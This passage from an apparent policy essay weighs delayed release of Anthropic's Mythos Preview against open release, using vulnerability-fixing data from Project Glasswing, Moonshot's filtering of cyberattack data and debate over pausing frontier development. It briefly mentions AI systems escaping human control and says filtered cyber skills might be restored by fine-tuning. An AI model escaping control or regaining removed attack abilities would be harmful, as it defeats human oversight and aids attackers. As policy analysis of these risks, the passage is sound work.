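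She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could guard the few large stores, but eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would make every landowner a suspect. A permanent ban on access to a fixed AI capability would become more invasive and less effective in the same way.

Toner therefore agrees with EleutherAI that permanent withholding fails, but still sees value in delay. A government or developer can lengthen the buffer by restricting access for a limited time or by forecasting the danger earlier. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret, rivals might have taken longer to match it, but most defenders would not have known they needed to prepare.

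She admits that this strategy could fail if the buffer is too short or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. If AI advances so fast that several dangers arrive within a few years, she is pessimistic. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, since nobody has experience with that problem.

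### What defenders did with the time

Finding flaws was the easier part of the partners' work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

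Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 by 22 May. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

By convention, a developer has 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, which takes up much of the buffer that withholding a model provides. If a flaw is reported on the first day and fixed on the ninetieth, and an open-weight model catches up after four months, users have about a month to install the update before then. With a seven-month lag, they have about four months.

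Nearly five months after Anthropic's Glasswing project began, fewer than a tenth of its 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). At that pace, Anthropic would need almost four more years to report the rest. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 findings as fixed, while the company's dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he took the numbers from Anthropic's own records.

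Many of the findings were less serious than Claude had judged. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called only 51.3% serious. The low number of fixes may therefore make the remaining danger look greater than it is.

The ledger also understates the programme's benefit, because it covers open-source projects and leaves out most of partners' fixes to their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one browser version outnumber all the fixes marked in the ledger. Companies fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. They could change their own code without waiting for a volunteer to review a report.

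In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked the public to trust it without details. Anthropic replies that publishing details of a flaw before users have the patch would help attackers. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's evidence partly supports him, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws, but Mythos did have an advantage in building exploits.

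The delay therefore mostly helped organisations with engineers to spare. Future delays would achieve more if someone paid to repair open-source software before the next such model arrived.

### The case against withholding

One drawback of withholding a model is that it limits safety research, which was EleutherAI's first argument for release. Stella Biderman, a member of EleutherAI, told the US Senate that the decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on what such models can do, where they fail and how they are biased. AISI worries about open-weight models but uses them for some of its safety research.

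A supporter of delay can answer that researchers may study an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, and that a developer can give selected researchers early access, as Anthropic gave AISI. Early access works for a government institute, but it is less help to an unknown graduate student or to anyone whose work requires changing the weights. Still, EleutherAI conceded part of the case for delay when it said it would not release a model far beyond any other.

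Withholding a model also concentrates power. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the June expansion. A private company had decided who could use its best model to defend themselves. Ten days after the expansion, a government order cut off all foreign users from the company's newest models.

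The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues more broadly against strict state control. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. On this view, a similar regime for AI would take at least as much effort and be harder to enforce.

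Toner shares this fear of a permanent regime, and would answer that a delay of months doesn't require one. That is true for any single capability. But a new model starts a new delay every few months, so the same few companies are always ahead, and everyone else gets each capability only after those companies have a better one.

The third objection is that restriction creates a false sense of security. Withholding Mythos Preview doesn't remove the flaws in a program, and another model may find them. The security firm AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, where people learned to deal with faked pictures instead of banning the program.

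Toner also wants people to study attacks and build defences, but she and EleutherAI disagree about whether defenders should have a head start. A head start is valuable for software flaws because a patch takes weeks to write and longer to reach every user, while an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it. If everyone had received Mythos Preview on 7 April, many flaws would have become easy to exploit before anyone had fixed them.

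The value of delay therefore depends on whether anyone can repair the weakness in the time available. EleutherAI was writing about misleading text, which no company could patch, so six months of restricted access would have changed little. A new vaccine or a safer power grid may take years, so a delay of four to seven months would only give people time to start work on it. Software flaws can often be patched within months, which is why restricting Mythos Preview was easier to defend than withholding GPT-2.

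### Followers can withhold too

A follower can choose not to release everything it can build. Moonshot says it removed cyberattack data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the model's score on an internal exploit test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The failure rate doubled, but the model still succeeded about four times in five. The test is Moonshot's own, so the result can't be compared with Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench.

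An attacker might also be able to restore what Moonshot removed. AISI found that data filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and largely preserved other abilities, but that fine-tuning might undo it. If the same is true of cyber skills, filtering will stop people who only download the model, but not a skilled group with its own collection of exploits.

Moonshot's decision weakens the inference that if well-funded actors can replicate a model, bad actors will get its dangerous capabilities too. It shows that a company can match a leader in general ability and still try not to pass on a particular danger. If every developer near the frontier did the same, criminals would wait longer for those capabilities, even though the scaling laws had not changed. But a single developer could end the delay by publishing an unfiltered model.

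### The lead as a limit on a pause

Some people want the leading developers to slow down, not just keep finished models private. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the American lead over Chinese projects limits how far democracies can slow down, because if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible, to leave room for caution.

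How long American companies could pause without losing their lead depends on whether that lead is measured by the two-month lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro at release or the seven-month average for Chinese models. A pause would also leave less time for a later one. If companies with a seven-month lead paused for four months, they would have three months left for the next emergency, unless they first pulled ahead again.

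Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that nobody has said how large the lead must be. When she asked people in Washington, none had a clear answer, and she infers from their policies that they think "the larger, the better". Chinese models have trailed American ones in every comparison she cites from the past year, yet Americans still say that China is about to win. If no lead is ever enough, "get ahead first" will always be an argument against regulating how fast AI develops.

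Qian thinks much of this anxiety comes from Chinese advantages that would not matter during a pause. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but that can't make up for the advanced chips it lacks. Chinese researchers in the United States aren't returning home in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

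Her criticism of the missing number is convincing, but it doesn't remove Amodei's constraint. The lead is real but only a few months long, and a longer pause would be a gamble on what Chinese developers did next. Amodei's rule may be too strict, because it assumes that followers would progress just as fast while the leaders paused. If half of a follower's progress came from the leaders' new work, a four-month pause would reduce the lead by only two months.
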